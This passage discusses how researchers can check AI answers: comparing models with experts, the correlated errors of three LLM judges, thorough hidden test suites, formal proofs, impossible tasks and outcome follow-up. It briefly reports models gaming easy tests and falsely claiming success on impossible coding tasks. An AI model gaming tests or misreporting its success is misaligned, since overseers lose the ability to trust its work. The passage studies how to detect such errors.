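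This design still depends on experts who can recognize errors, and in some tasks models already match the experts. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students in political science, classified texts from 14 published studies and had 13 models do the same. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. When a model and a student disagreed, there was no strong reason to assume that the student was right. Law professors likewise preferred AI answers to their colleagues' about three-quarters of the time.

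Using other models as the reference standard does not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, as judges of paired answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula for effective numbers, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If the model under study shares these weaknesses, the judges may also miss its most convincing errors.

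Some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Researchers can run a program on a large set of tests, for example. The tests have to be thorough and kept out of training, because a model rewarded for passing a few easy tests may write programs that fail harder ones, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A program that passes every test may still be wrong, so the false acceptance rate measured this way is a minimum.

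In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language that a computer program checks step by step. A lay reader and an expert could judge the same argument that the program checks. The program confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions and definitions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim. An argument may be right even if the model can't produce a formal proof of it, so formal checking is better at confirming right answers than at identifying wrong ones.

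Researchers can also build tasks whose answers they know in advance. The 2026 test that Bowkis and colleagues cite used impossible coding tasks, so any report of success was false. Reviewers could judge such reports alongside honest ones, and the researchers would know which were false without asking an expert. But impossible tasks reveal only one kind of error, false claims of success.

Researchers can judge advice by what happens later. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, for example, customers learned whether their purchases met their needs. Outcomes are a noisier standard for health or legal advice, because people sometimes do well after bad advice or badly after good advice. Researchers would need many cases and, where ethical, would ideally assign people to different advice at random. They would also have to follow up people who ignored the advice, since the outcomes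 of those who took it show only part of its effect.
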